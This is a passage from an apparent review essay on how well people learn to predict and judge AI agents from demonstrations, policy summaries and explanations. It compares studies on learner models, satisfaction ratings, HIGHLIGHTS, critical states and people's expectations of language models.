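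A model that permanently eliminates beliefs can't handle such answers. If Ruth has seen the two-step detour, the model keeps only mud penalties of two steps or more. If she then sends the robot through mud to save two steps, no remaining belief fits both observations. Lee and colleagues instead used a particle filter, a set of possible beliefs whose weights rise and fall. Suppose it contains penalties of 1, 3 and 5 steps with equal weights, and each observation multiplies the weights of conflicting beliefs by 0.1. (In the actual method, the factor depends on how strongly a belief conflicts.) After the demonstration, the probabilities are 5%, 48% and 48%. After Ruth's wrong answer, each returns to 33%, so the teacher knows that the lesson had no effect.

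The study compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group after two participants were removed. The first group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance by the 2022 method. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they got it wrong. If participants in the third group made a mistake, they saw the correct route and an extra demonstration aimed at the mistake, then took more tests until they got one right. The median total number of demonstrations and tests was the same for every group, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard.

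| Teaching | Average regret on the final tests |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| With tests, corrections and extra lessons for mistakes | 0.24 |

Regret, the reward lost compared with the best route, was 43% lower with the third method than with the first (p = 0.027). Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard domain, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

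This is the clearest improvement in any of these teaching experiments, but it can't be credited to the learner model alone. Tests and corrections produced about 70% of the reduction without adapting any later demonstrations to the participant, and the second group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The third group also got extra practice on the points its participants had misunderstood. Isolating the effect of the learner model would have required another group that received as many extra lessons on the same mistakes, but with randomly chosen demonstrations.

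Narayan used a fixed series of lessons produced with the same kind of learner model. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly gave explanations that suggested goal inference, and only two mostly described imitation. The others tended to restate the task, say how confused or confident they were, or write something that fitted no category. Those 15 also did better than most of the others on the final tests. This supports the assumption behind the lessons, at least for small grids with a few features. It doesn't show that the lessons were well chosen, because all participants received the same ones. The two imitators may also have done badly because the lessons were designed for people who infer goals.

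Narayan tried to anticipate misunderstandings without a formal model by having one group correct wrong routes. On one test, for example, most of the earlier participants' mistakes came from believing that mud is penalized less than two steps. Correcting such routes had no significant benefit, but the study was so small that it could have detected only a very large one.

### A Bayesian method without human participants

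Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), also starts from what the user already believes. It criticises earlier Bayesian methods because they consider only a fixed list of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one and takes longer to process the longer it is. The new method draws samples from a continuous range of reward functions instead, and scores a possible demonstration by

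P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R̃)

The numerator is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s under its true reward function, R\*. The denominator is the average probability of the same action under the reward functions R̃ that the user might believe in. If the agent goes left with 90% probability and the user would have expected 30%, the score is 3. If the user would have expected 85%, the score is about 1.06, and the demonstration is hardly worth showing. The method then plans a sequence of actions with the highest total score, just as an agent plans for reward.

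Choudhury and colleagues illustrate their method on a small grid with three goals. They report that it reduced policy loss compared with baseline methods, but they leave experiments with people and comparisons with other machine-teaching methods to future work. Like the 2022 method, it favours demonstrations that the user would not expect, so it might also confuse beginners unless the teacher limits how surprising the first examples can be.

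### Learner models or simple coverage

Coverage is attractive because the teacher doesn't have to know how people think. An example of each strategy helps Omar, who copies, and doesn't harm Ruth. It also prevents the worst mistake in the driving experiment, where people who saw one strategy assumed there was no other.

But somebody has to decide what counts as a strategy. In the driving simulator, merging in front and merging behind were natural categories. For the doctor, the obvious categories would be the program's four choices of treatment, and she could see one patient for each. She would learn that all four occur, but not which blood values lead to them. If the teacher also separates high from low values of six blood measurements, there are already 2⁶ = 64 kinds of patient, far more than she could study in a short summary. Choosing which to leave out requires some view of how she will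 generalise, so a teacher who aims for coverage still eventually needs a model of the learner.

A learner model is most useful for choosing examples within a strategy. Suppose the car merges in front when the gap is at least 30 metres and behind otherwise. A passenger who has seen it merge behind at 5 metres and in front at 35 might reasonably put the limit halfway, at 20 metres, and would then be wrong about every gap between 20 and 30. Examples at 29 and 31 metres would be ideal for a learner who could measure the gaps exactly, but a person may see two nearly identical situations in which the car does opposite things for no apparent reason. Examples at 22 and 38 metres also have their midpoint at 30, and a person could tell them apart. To choose them, the teacher needs a model of both what people can distinguish and what they infer.

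The evidence so far supports covering the agent's main strategies first and using a learner model to choose and order the examples. The best-performing group in the driving experiment received roughly this, and the gradual introduction of features in the 2022 study also supports it. Where the teacher can ask questions, a few tests with corrections are probably more useful than a more elaborate model, since they reveal misunderstandings that no model predicted.

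How much to rely on the learner model also depends on whether it assumes the features that people notice. In the 2022 and 2024 studies, participants and models worked from the same list of features. A passenger in a real car has no such list and may think the car brakes because of the colour of the traffic ahead or the time of day. An algorithm that considers only distance and speed would never choose an example to correct that belief.

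## Whether satisfaction shows that people understood the agent

A prediction test takes a lot of preparation because researchers need suitable test states, the agent's action in each, and enough questions to outweigh lucky guesses. Asking people to rate the demonstrations takes a minute and works with any agent, including one whose policy nobody can query.

Ratings can also capture what a prediction test misses, such as effort and willingness to use a system. A doctor who finds it tiresome to study a dozen patients' records may never open a policy summary again, even if it would have taught her a lot. People also don't always prefer what works best for them. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a slower way of entering data, as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative.

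### The explanation satisfaction scale

Researchers often take their questions from a scale by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018). *Metrics for Explainable AI* defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. People rate whether an explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, helps them use the system and lets them judge when to trust it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring actual understanding separately. In their model, they hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to a good understanding, and so to good performance.

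To check the scale, they first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which items were essential or useful, and dropped one that many found confusing. Experts then wrote good explanations of how cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation work, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong. Eight volunteers gave the good explanations an average of 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. The difference is large, but with so few people it was not significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.08). The printed F of 0.455 is probably a misprint for 4.55, which would give p ≈ 0.077.

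This suggests that people notice errors and irrelevant details. It doesn't show whether they would notice that a correct, relevant-sounding explanation had taught them nothing.

### Ratings that followed effort

An early experiment compared people's ratings of explanations with their accuracy and response time. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) invented a program that recommends food or medicine to aliens, and showed participants the rules it supposedly used. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. After each answer, but before learning whether it was right, they rated how easy the explanation had been to use, which the researchers called "subjective satisfaction". The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367, mostly excluding those who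 had failed the practice questions.

Each extra concept that the rules defined made people take about six seconds longer to answer correctly and worsened the rating by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Longer rules also slowed correct answers and worsened the rating, but by less. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, so a designer could have used the ratings to tell which rules took less work, but not which led to more correct answers.

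This may be partly because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed participants down instead of making them less accurate. Lage, Chen and colleagues also point out that online workers earn more per hour when tasks are quick, which could make them prefer quick ones. Ratings did match accuracy when the researchers compared types of question. Participants found questions about a changed situation harder than plain predictions, and got fewer of them right.

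### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would let a stranger use a photocopier first if he gave an empty reason, such as having to make copies. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) call such explanations placebic. They tested whether satisfaction ratings differ between placebic explanations and actionable ones, which contain information people can use.

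Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American public pension, to get the highest total payout. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants saw each person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

The researchers divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone worked through ten practice scenarios and saw the best filing ages after each one. One group saw nothing else. The other two also received messages from an "AI agent", which were placebic for one group and actionable for the other. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The actionable message was that this person had a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase the monthly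 payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without messages.

| Average error | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

On the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Compared with the group without explanations, its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036). The researchers also report that placebic explanations and no explanations led to equivalent errors. However, their standard for equivalence was generous. It allowed a difference of up to half a year, almost as large as the actionable group's 0.53-year lead over the placebic group.

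After the test, participants rated the practice section, the agent and the explanatory power of its messages, each with three statements on a seven-point scale. The last column of the table converts the correlations into estimates of how often, in a randomly chosen pair of participants, the person with the higher rating would also have the smaller error. This assumes that ratings and errors are normally distributed.

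| Rating | Actionable against placebic | Correlation with test error | Higher rating, smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | No significant difference (p = 0.45) | −0.39 | 63% |
| Satisfaction with the agent | Equivalent within half a point | −0.07 | 52% |
| Explanatory power | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | −0.32 | 60% |

Satisfaction with the agent was therefore almost useless for finding out who had learned or which messages had helped them learn. But two of the three statements used to measure it were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent without learning from it. The ratings of explanatory power are closer to Hoffman and colleagues' scale, and the evidence against them is weaker. They were 0.3 standard deviations higher for the actionable messages, about half the size of the difference in test errors. The experiment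 would have needed about 175 people per group to detect a 0.3 standard deviation difference reliably.

The other two correlations may make ratings look more informative than they are. Participants saw their error and bonus after each test scenario, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the questionnaire. Someone who has just missed the best age by four years is unlikely to agree that the practice section prepared them well. The correlations would probably be weaker if people gave their ratings before the test, and researchers who wanted to skip the test would have to rely on those ratings.

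The participants were learning about pensions and didn't have to predict an agent from demonstrations. The solved practice cases were a little like demonstrations, since Omar could have copied the ages from the most similar couple. A placebic message for the delivery robot might be the caption "The robot chose this route because the route suited its goals."

Shymanski and colleagues had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). People who received actionable explanations did better on the tests than those who received placebic ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

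### Ratings by people who predicted an agent

Other researchers have collected ratings from people who had to predict an agent, and in some of these experiments ratings and accuracy rose together. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people an agent that had to reach a green square while avoiding certain coloured shapes. Participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down, without knowing which shapes were dangerous. The software chose the dangerous shape after the first prediction, so that everyone got that prediction wrong. Participants then saw the correct move, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The researchers measured accuracy on the next two predictions.

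| Shown along with the correct move | Both predictions right | Average rating for understandability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the danger on the other route | 18 of 21 | 4.38 |
| The average reward that the agent expected on each route | 14 of 21 | 3.28 |
| A map of the rewards it expected | 12 of 19 | 3.00 |
| Nothing | 11 of 20 | – |

The people in the last row had seen only what the agent did, as in an experiment on demonstrations. Over half of them predicted both moves correctly, compared with a quarter expected from guessing.

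On average, participants also rated the sentences highest on every question except the one about trust. They found the sentences significantly easier to understand than either of the other explanations, and more satisfying and complete than the map. For accuracy, only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant. The ratings may reflect a real difference in learning that two predictions per person were too few to reveal, or people may simply prefer sentences to numbers.

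Alabdulkarim and colleagues also found that 89% of the people who called their explanation useful had made both predictions correctly. Judging from the other figures, only about half of the remaining people who saw explanations did so. But these participants, too, had seen the correct answers before they gave their opinions.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar agreement for teams of agents. With a new kind of explanation, people answered more questions correctly about which tasks the team would complete, and they rated the explanation higher. In both studies, the better explanation was probably both clearer and more informative. To find out which quality people are rating, researchers need explanations that have one without the other, like the placebic messages about pensions.

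The Ms. Pac-Man study was less encouraging. Towers and colleagues asked participants how easy it was to identify the agents' goals from each kind of explanation and how well they had understood the explanation. Neither rating correlated with accuracy for any of the four kinds. For three of them, this is partly because participants were mostly guessing, so their accuracy differed mainly by luck, which no rating can predict. More worryingly, participants were often very confident when they were doing little better than chance.

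Participants learned more from the videos, but each answered only four questions. The spread of the scores suggests that, with so few questions, even a perfect measure of individual skill would have correlated with scores at only about 0.6. Confidence in single answers was more informative than the general ratings. Higher confidence went with more correct answers for the videos, but with fewer for the sentence naming the agent's next action.

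Asking people how well they can predict a system may therefore work better than asking how satisfied they are. Schuff and colleagues tested their questionnaire on this feeling with 200 people, who had to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. People who felt more able to predict the program were more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. But explanations made participants feel more able to predict the program without improving their accuracy. Making the program more random lowered their accuracy but did not make them feel less able to predict it.

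These results are consistent if the feeling depends partly on a person's ability and partly on the system's presentation. The feeling could then help identify which of two people understands a program better, but not reliably show which of two explanations people learned more from. The same may be true of the pension study, where ratings were more closely related to individual performance than to the kind of message. Confidence can change for similar reasons in other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's own decisions became more accurate when they saw a program's prediction. When they then saw an explanation, they became more confident but no more accurate.

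### Two meanings of "objective"

Researchers disagree about whether people's predictions of an agent's actions are an objective measure, because they use different criteria for objectivity. Gyevnar and Towers count predictions as objective because we can check each one against what the agent does. Qing and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "objective" for measures that need no human feedback. They list predictions under subjective assessment, together with confidence, because people produce them and may be biased.

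| Measure | Do people produce the data? | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction accuracy of people | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction accuracy of an algorithm | No | Yes |

Readers who see that "subjective measures" improved should therefore check whether people predicted the agent better or only liked the explanation more. Qing and colleagues are right that people's answers can still be biased when a question has a correct answer, as the preference for answering "survive" in the Ms. Pac-Man study showed. Prediction tests need careful design for this reason, but they still measure something different from opinion.

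They call their score for predictions a "hit rate", but it averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions, so a perfect predictor scores zero. It also treats actions as quantities. If left, right, up and down are numbered 1 to 4, predicting down for an agent that goes left counts as nine times as bad as predicting right. Squared differences make sense for steering angles, but for moves on a grid it is better to count correct predictions.

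### Doing without people

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) go further in *XRL-Bench*, a set of software tools for comparing explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. They also class human predictions as subjective, and prefer measures that don't involve people. They argue that the results of human studies depend on who takes the test, that people favour simple and persuasive explanations, and that the studies take time and money.

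Their software evaluates explanations that rank the features of a state by importance to the agent's decision. It measures fidelity, or how well an explanation matches the agent's actual reasons. If an explanation ranks mud as the most important feature for a delivery robot, the software can hide the mud from the robot and check whether it picks a different action, or change the value for mud slightly and measure how much the robot's output changes. The software also measures stability, which is high if small changes to a situation leave the explanation much the same.

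Such tests can expose an explanation that people find convincing but that is unrelated to the agent's decisions. They are also easy to repeat, but different tests can give conflicting results, as they did for two methods of explaining an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Measure | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Actions unchanged after hiding important features (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.613 |
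| Change in output after altering important features slightly (higher is better) | 0.452 | 0.646 |
| Change in output after altering unimportant features slightly (lower is better) | 0.522 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, was the best of seven methods by the first measure, and TabularLIME was the worst. But TabularLIME was clearly better than TabularSHAP by the other two measures. Altering the features that TabularSHAP ranked as unimportant even changed the agent's output more than altering those it ranked as important. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of small random alterations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common version of fidelity, which measures how much worse the agent performs after researchers remove whatever the explanation identified as critical. Researchers therefore still have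 to choose what counts as a good explanation, even when their measure doesn't involve people.

Fidelity also means little for a single demonstration, because the agent really did what the recording shows. Accurate recordings can still mislead people, as they did in the driving experiment. For a policy summary, the closest equivalent to a fidelity test is checking whether an algorithm can reconstruct the policy from it, but people may learn much less from the same summary, as they did on the 2019 grid. Qing and colleagues consider measures that don't involve people rigorous and fair, but concede that such measures may be imprecise about whether an explanation is correct.

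The two kinds of evidence work best together. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked the models behind their sentences, which picked the agent's own action 72% of the time. In the remaining states, a clear and popular sentence could give the wrong reason. In Xiong and colleagues' most practical example, engineers used TabularSHAP to find out why a character in a fighting game attacked twice before using a special move. The explanation showed that the move was unavailable when it should have been available, and the engineers traced this to a programming error. This is a single case without a comparison group, but it shows people using an explanation to fix an agent, which a fidelity score cannot show.

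### What ratings are good for

Ratings are the natural way to find out whether people find a summary clear, tiring or worth using again. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommends collecting ratings from experts while a system is still in development, when a complaint can lead to a change. In the 2022 delivery-robot study, participants rated the surprising demonstrations as more mentally demanding, although overall test scores did not differ significantly. A designer choosing between the two sets could reasonably consider that effort.

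An overall satisfaction score is less useful for deciding what to change than answers to questions about particular problems, such as whether twelve cases were too many to compare. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people who were satisfied with an explanation also tended to rate it as complete, consistent, trustworthy and feasible to act on. They may have noticed all of these qualities, or a good general impression may have raised every rating.

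Designers who only maximise ratings may also discard demonstrations that teach well. Schuff and colleagues describe a study in which students in active classes learned more than students who listened to lectures, but felt that they had learned less. Similarly, a summary that makes people work out why a robot crossed the mud could teach them more but leave them feeling that they had learned less. The students' feelings were still worth measuring, because students who think they are learning nothing may stop trying.

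Researchers can also use confidence ratings to identify who is likely to rely on a wrong prediction, provided that they collect predictions as well. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that the agent will go left from tile 7, and Omar is 55% sure that it will go right. If red scores 12, the agent goes right, and Ruth's high confidence is a reason to show her another demonstration. Researchers should ask how confident she is before she sees the agent move, because afterwards she will know whether she was right.

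## Whether predicting an agent helps people make decisions about it

A hospital choosing between two programs for recommending drugs wants the one that leads to better outcomes for patients. Its doctors might choose correctly even if they couldn't predict any of the programs' recommendations. Researchers disagree about how often better predictions lead to better decisions.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) state one side of the dispute in their title, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People usually need some idea of how an agent will behave, whatever they want to do with it. In experiments with 1,150 people across three realistic scenarios, Colin and colleagues tested methods that point out the influential parts of a program's input. These methods helped people understand the program much more in some scenarios than in others.

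On the other side, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, call predicting an AI's output a proxy task, an artificial substitute for what people actually have to do with it. Gyevnar and Towers, who include next-action prediction in their list of objective measures, also suspect that it has little practical application. The decisions people face require different kinds of knowledge:

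| Decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which of two agents to use | Which one does the job better overall |
| When to take over from an agent | When it is about to do something unacceptable |
| Where to deploy an agent | In which kinds of situation it does well enough |
| Whether to accept a recommendation | Whether this particular one is right |

### Predicting an AI's answer and using it

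Buçinca and colleagues ran one experiment on prediction and another on decisions, using the same simulated AI. In the first, 183 people saw pictures of 24 meals and read how much fat each contained. They predicted whether the AI would decide that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. For half the meals, the AI's explanation was four pictures of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI got six meals wrong, for example when it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

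In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 worked without the AI. The similar plates now came with the AI's judgment of them, which makes them much like demonstrations.

| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct on all meals | 64% | 64% |
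| Predicting the AI: correct on meals where it erred | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting the AI: share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. When they made their own decisions, they preferred the explanations that were worse at helping them notice the AI's errors, which is more evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to performance. The prediction scores did not indicate that similar plates would help people catch errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

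This is a good reason not to rely on prediction scores alone, but it is a weaker contradiction than the title suggests. Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, and overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly. The difference was in the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong.

The prediction test was also odd because it gave people the true fat content. If the AI's decision was wrong on exactly the six meals with errors, anyone who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%, well above the average of 64%. A test on which people can score higher by ignoring the explanations is unlikely to show which explanation is more useful.

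People who worked alone made the right decision 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those who saw only recommendations scored 68%, and those who also saw explanations scored 74%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. The explanations helped people reject some wrong recommendations, but people also rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them and accept the AI's recommendation. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, a prediction test measures what people can learn from demonstrations when they study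 them, which may be much more than a busy doctor would learn.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested a decision directly. Their algorithm makes a policy summary from the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state by

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the total score that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance is therefore the difference between its best and worst actions. On the eight-tile grid, with red worth 0 and ignoring moves off the edge, the values are:

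| Tile | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | −2 | 10 |

Ruth and Omar saw the agent on tiles 1, 2 and 5. A summary of the most important states would have started with tile 7, where a wrong move ends the run on red, and would have settled their disagreement about that tile. It would have done so partly by luck, because the formula measures how much the agent has to lose in a state, and the stakes can be high even when every observer already knows what the agent will do there.

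HIGHLIGHTS selects the five most important states from 50 games played by the agent. It shows each in a 40-step clip, so people can see what led up to it and what followed. Because the five clips may all show the same kind of narrow escape, Amir and Amir also made a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A moderately important state can then stay in the summary if nothing else resembles it, which serves much the same purpose as covering each of an agent's strategies.

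Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents, without the scores, and chose which agent should play for them. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, by choosing clips at random, and by taking the first clips from the agent's play.

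The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. (The printed p value of 0.001 doesn't match the test statistic, which gives about 0.008.) The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips. The first clips were particularly misleading about the best and worst agents, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on and people thought it would soon lose.

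A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which produces more varied summaries, clearly improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who have seen a short summary don't know what it left out.

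Participants in these experiments did not have to predict an agent's moves. They often explained their choices by what an agent had managed to do, such as eating ghosts, which someone could judge without being able to predict its moves. The experiments therefore show that people can choose well between agents from demonstrations, but they do not show whether those who chose well could also have predicted the agents better. Amir and Amir mention measuring prediction as future work.

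The task was also somewhat artificial, because the average scores would have given the answer immediately. A summary is more useful when an average hides the difference that matters, or when users want something the score doesn't measure.

### Knowing when to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, studied a case where averages reveal little. (Huang and two of the others had also worked on the 2017 driving experiment with opposite strategies.) They wanted people to know when to trust an agent and when to take control from it. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

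max Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) > t

The threshold t determines how many states count as critical. Using the average action's value instead of the worst action's makes a large difference when there are many actions. Suppose a car can choose among 200 steering angles. On an ordinary bridge, 199 of them are worth 10 and one, which drives off the edge, is worth −90. In an emergency, one angle is worth 10 and the other 199 are worth −90. HIGHLIGHTS gives both situations an importance of 100, while the critical-state formula gives the bridge 0.5 and the emergency 99.5. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness of HIGHLIGHTS, which relies on the worst action even when there are many and a sensible agent would never consider it.

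A second definition counts a state as critical when the entropy of the agent's choices there is low. Entropy is high when the agent chooses evenly among its actions and low when it strongly prefers a few. With four equally likely actions it is 1.39, and with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% it is 0.17. This definition requires an agent trained to act as randomly as it can while still earning high reward, and in practice Huang and colleagues found the formula based on values more reliable.

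They first tested how people react to flaws in a set of critical states, using the video game Pong. Each of 72 people either saw one of five sets of critical states or read only that the agent won 95% of its games. One set was correct. In the others, the agent made a wrong move, treated an unimportant state as critical (in a mild and a strong version), or failed to treat an important state as critical.

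People who saw a wrong move trusted the agent much less than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). Leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce trust, although the omission suggested that the agent would let balls through from one direction. People also took control more than they needed to. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in a similar critical state said they would still take over.

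The second study used two agents trained to steer a car past slower traffic. The first crashed about once in 700 time steps and the second about once in 640, but the second agent failed in some simple situations that the first had learned to handle. Sixty people saw both agents, each in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations.

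Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also reported trusting the worse agent less, but that difference was not significant. They were generally less inclined than the other groups to take control from either agent, which is appropriate for the better agent but could be dangerous with the worse one. The main analysis combined seven traffic situations, so it doesn't show whether people took over in the ones the worse agent could not handle.

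### A passenger who predicts almost everything

Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that treats stopping as critical at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. Stopping at an empty crosswalk is a small nuisance, but it suggests that the car may be responding to the crosswalk instead of the person. A user who notices this might refuse to ride in the car, or watch for people crossing elsewhere.

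Suppose the car ignores pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and Ruth and Omar have ridden in it for a month without meeting one. Ruth concludes that the car's goal is to avoid hitting anyone, so she expects it to brake for every pedestrian. Omar remembers only that it braked at crosswalks and drove on everywhere else. They both take a test on 1,000 situations, with each kind as common in the test as it is on the road.

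| Situation | Number | Ruth correct | Omar correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 990 | 990 | 900 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pedestrian elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 998 | 910 |

Ruth scores 99.8% and Omar 91%, but Omar is the safer person to have at the wheel. Most of his mistakes are about small changes of speed that don't matter. If we deduct 1 point for each of those and 1,000 for each failure to expect the car to drive at somebody, Omar loses 90 points and Ruth 2,000. A test of ordinary length would probably not reveal the problem. With 50 situations picked at random, the chance that none has a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

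Testing people on the most important states instead could miss an agent's mistakes, because HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method both rely on the agent's own estimates of what matters. Suppose a badly trained agent on the eight tiles estimates that red is worth as much as blue. At tile 7, it estimates 8 points for going left or right and 4 for going up, so the tile's importance falls from 10 to 4. Tiles 2, 4 and 5 now have the same importance as tile 7, so a short summary may leave out tile 7, where the agent could be about to walk onto red.

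The car has the same defect. If it doesn't recognise a person away from a crosswalk as a reason to brake, it won't count that state as critical, and the summary will omit it. Users would have to notice the omission, and in the Pong study people reacted much less to a missing state than to a visible mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a heavy burden on users here. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance estimates of several agents, so that a better-trained agent can flag a state that a worse one underrates. People who know the task could also list the situations that worry them, regardless of the agent's estimates.

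So the objection to proxy tasks seems strongest against tests of average accuracy on typical states. To take over at the right moment, Ruth has to predict that the car won't brake and know that it should. A prediction test that included enough such moments would measure part of what she needs to make that decision.

### From a model's answers to where people would use it

The agents discussed so far have a handful of actions on a grid, in a game or on a simulated road. Language models can do so many things that nobody can list the states in advance, and people have to decide where to use them after seeing a few examples. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another, which it calls the human generalization function.

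Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of exam questions and puzzles, and participants didn't know which model they were judging. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A model's knowledge of a television comedy, for example, is little evidence of how well it does arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 judgements.

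BERT, a small language model from 2018, was the best of several programs trained to predict when people would change their estimates. Given two pairs of questions, one that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it correctly distinguished them 81% of the time. A program given only whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). It is in effect a learner model, trained on people's judgements instead of derived from a theory such as goal inference or imitation.

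Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a more capable model leads to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees the first model's limits and uses it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. She concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general and uses it equally for all three subjects, so it is wrong a third of the time.

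To find out whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them by

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is people's belief that it will answer correctly, as estimated by BERT. A higher α makes misplaced confidence count for more. With α = 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. With α = 99, it suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues divided each score by the highest possible score.

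| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

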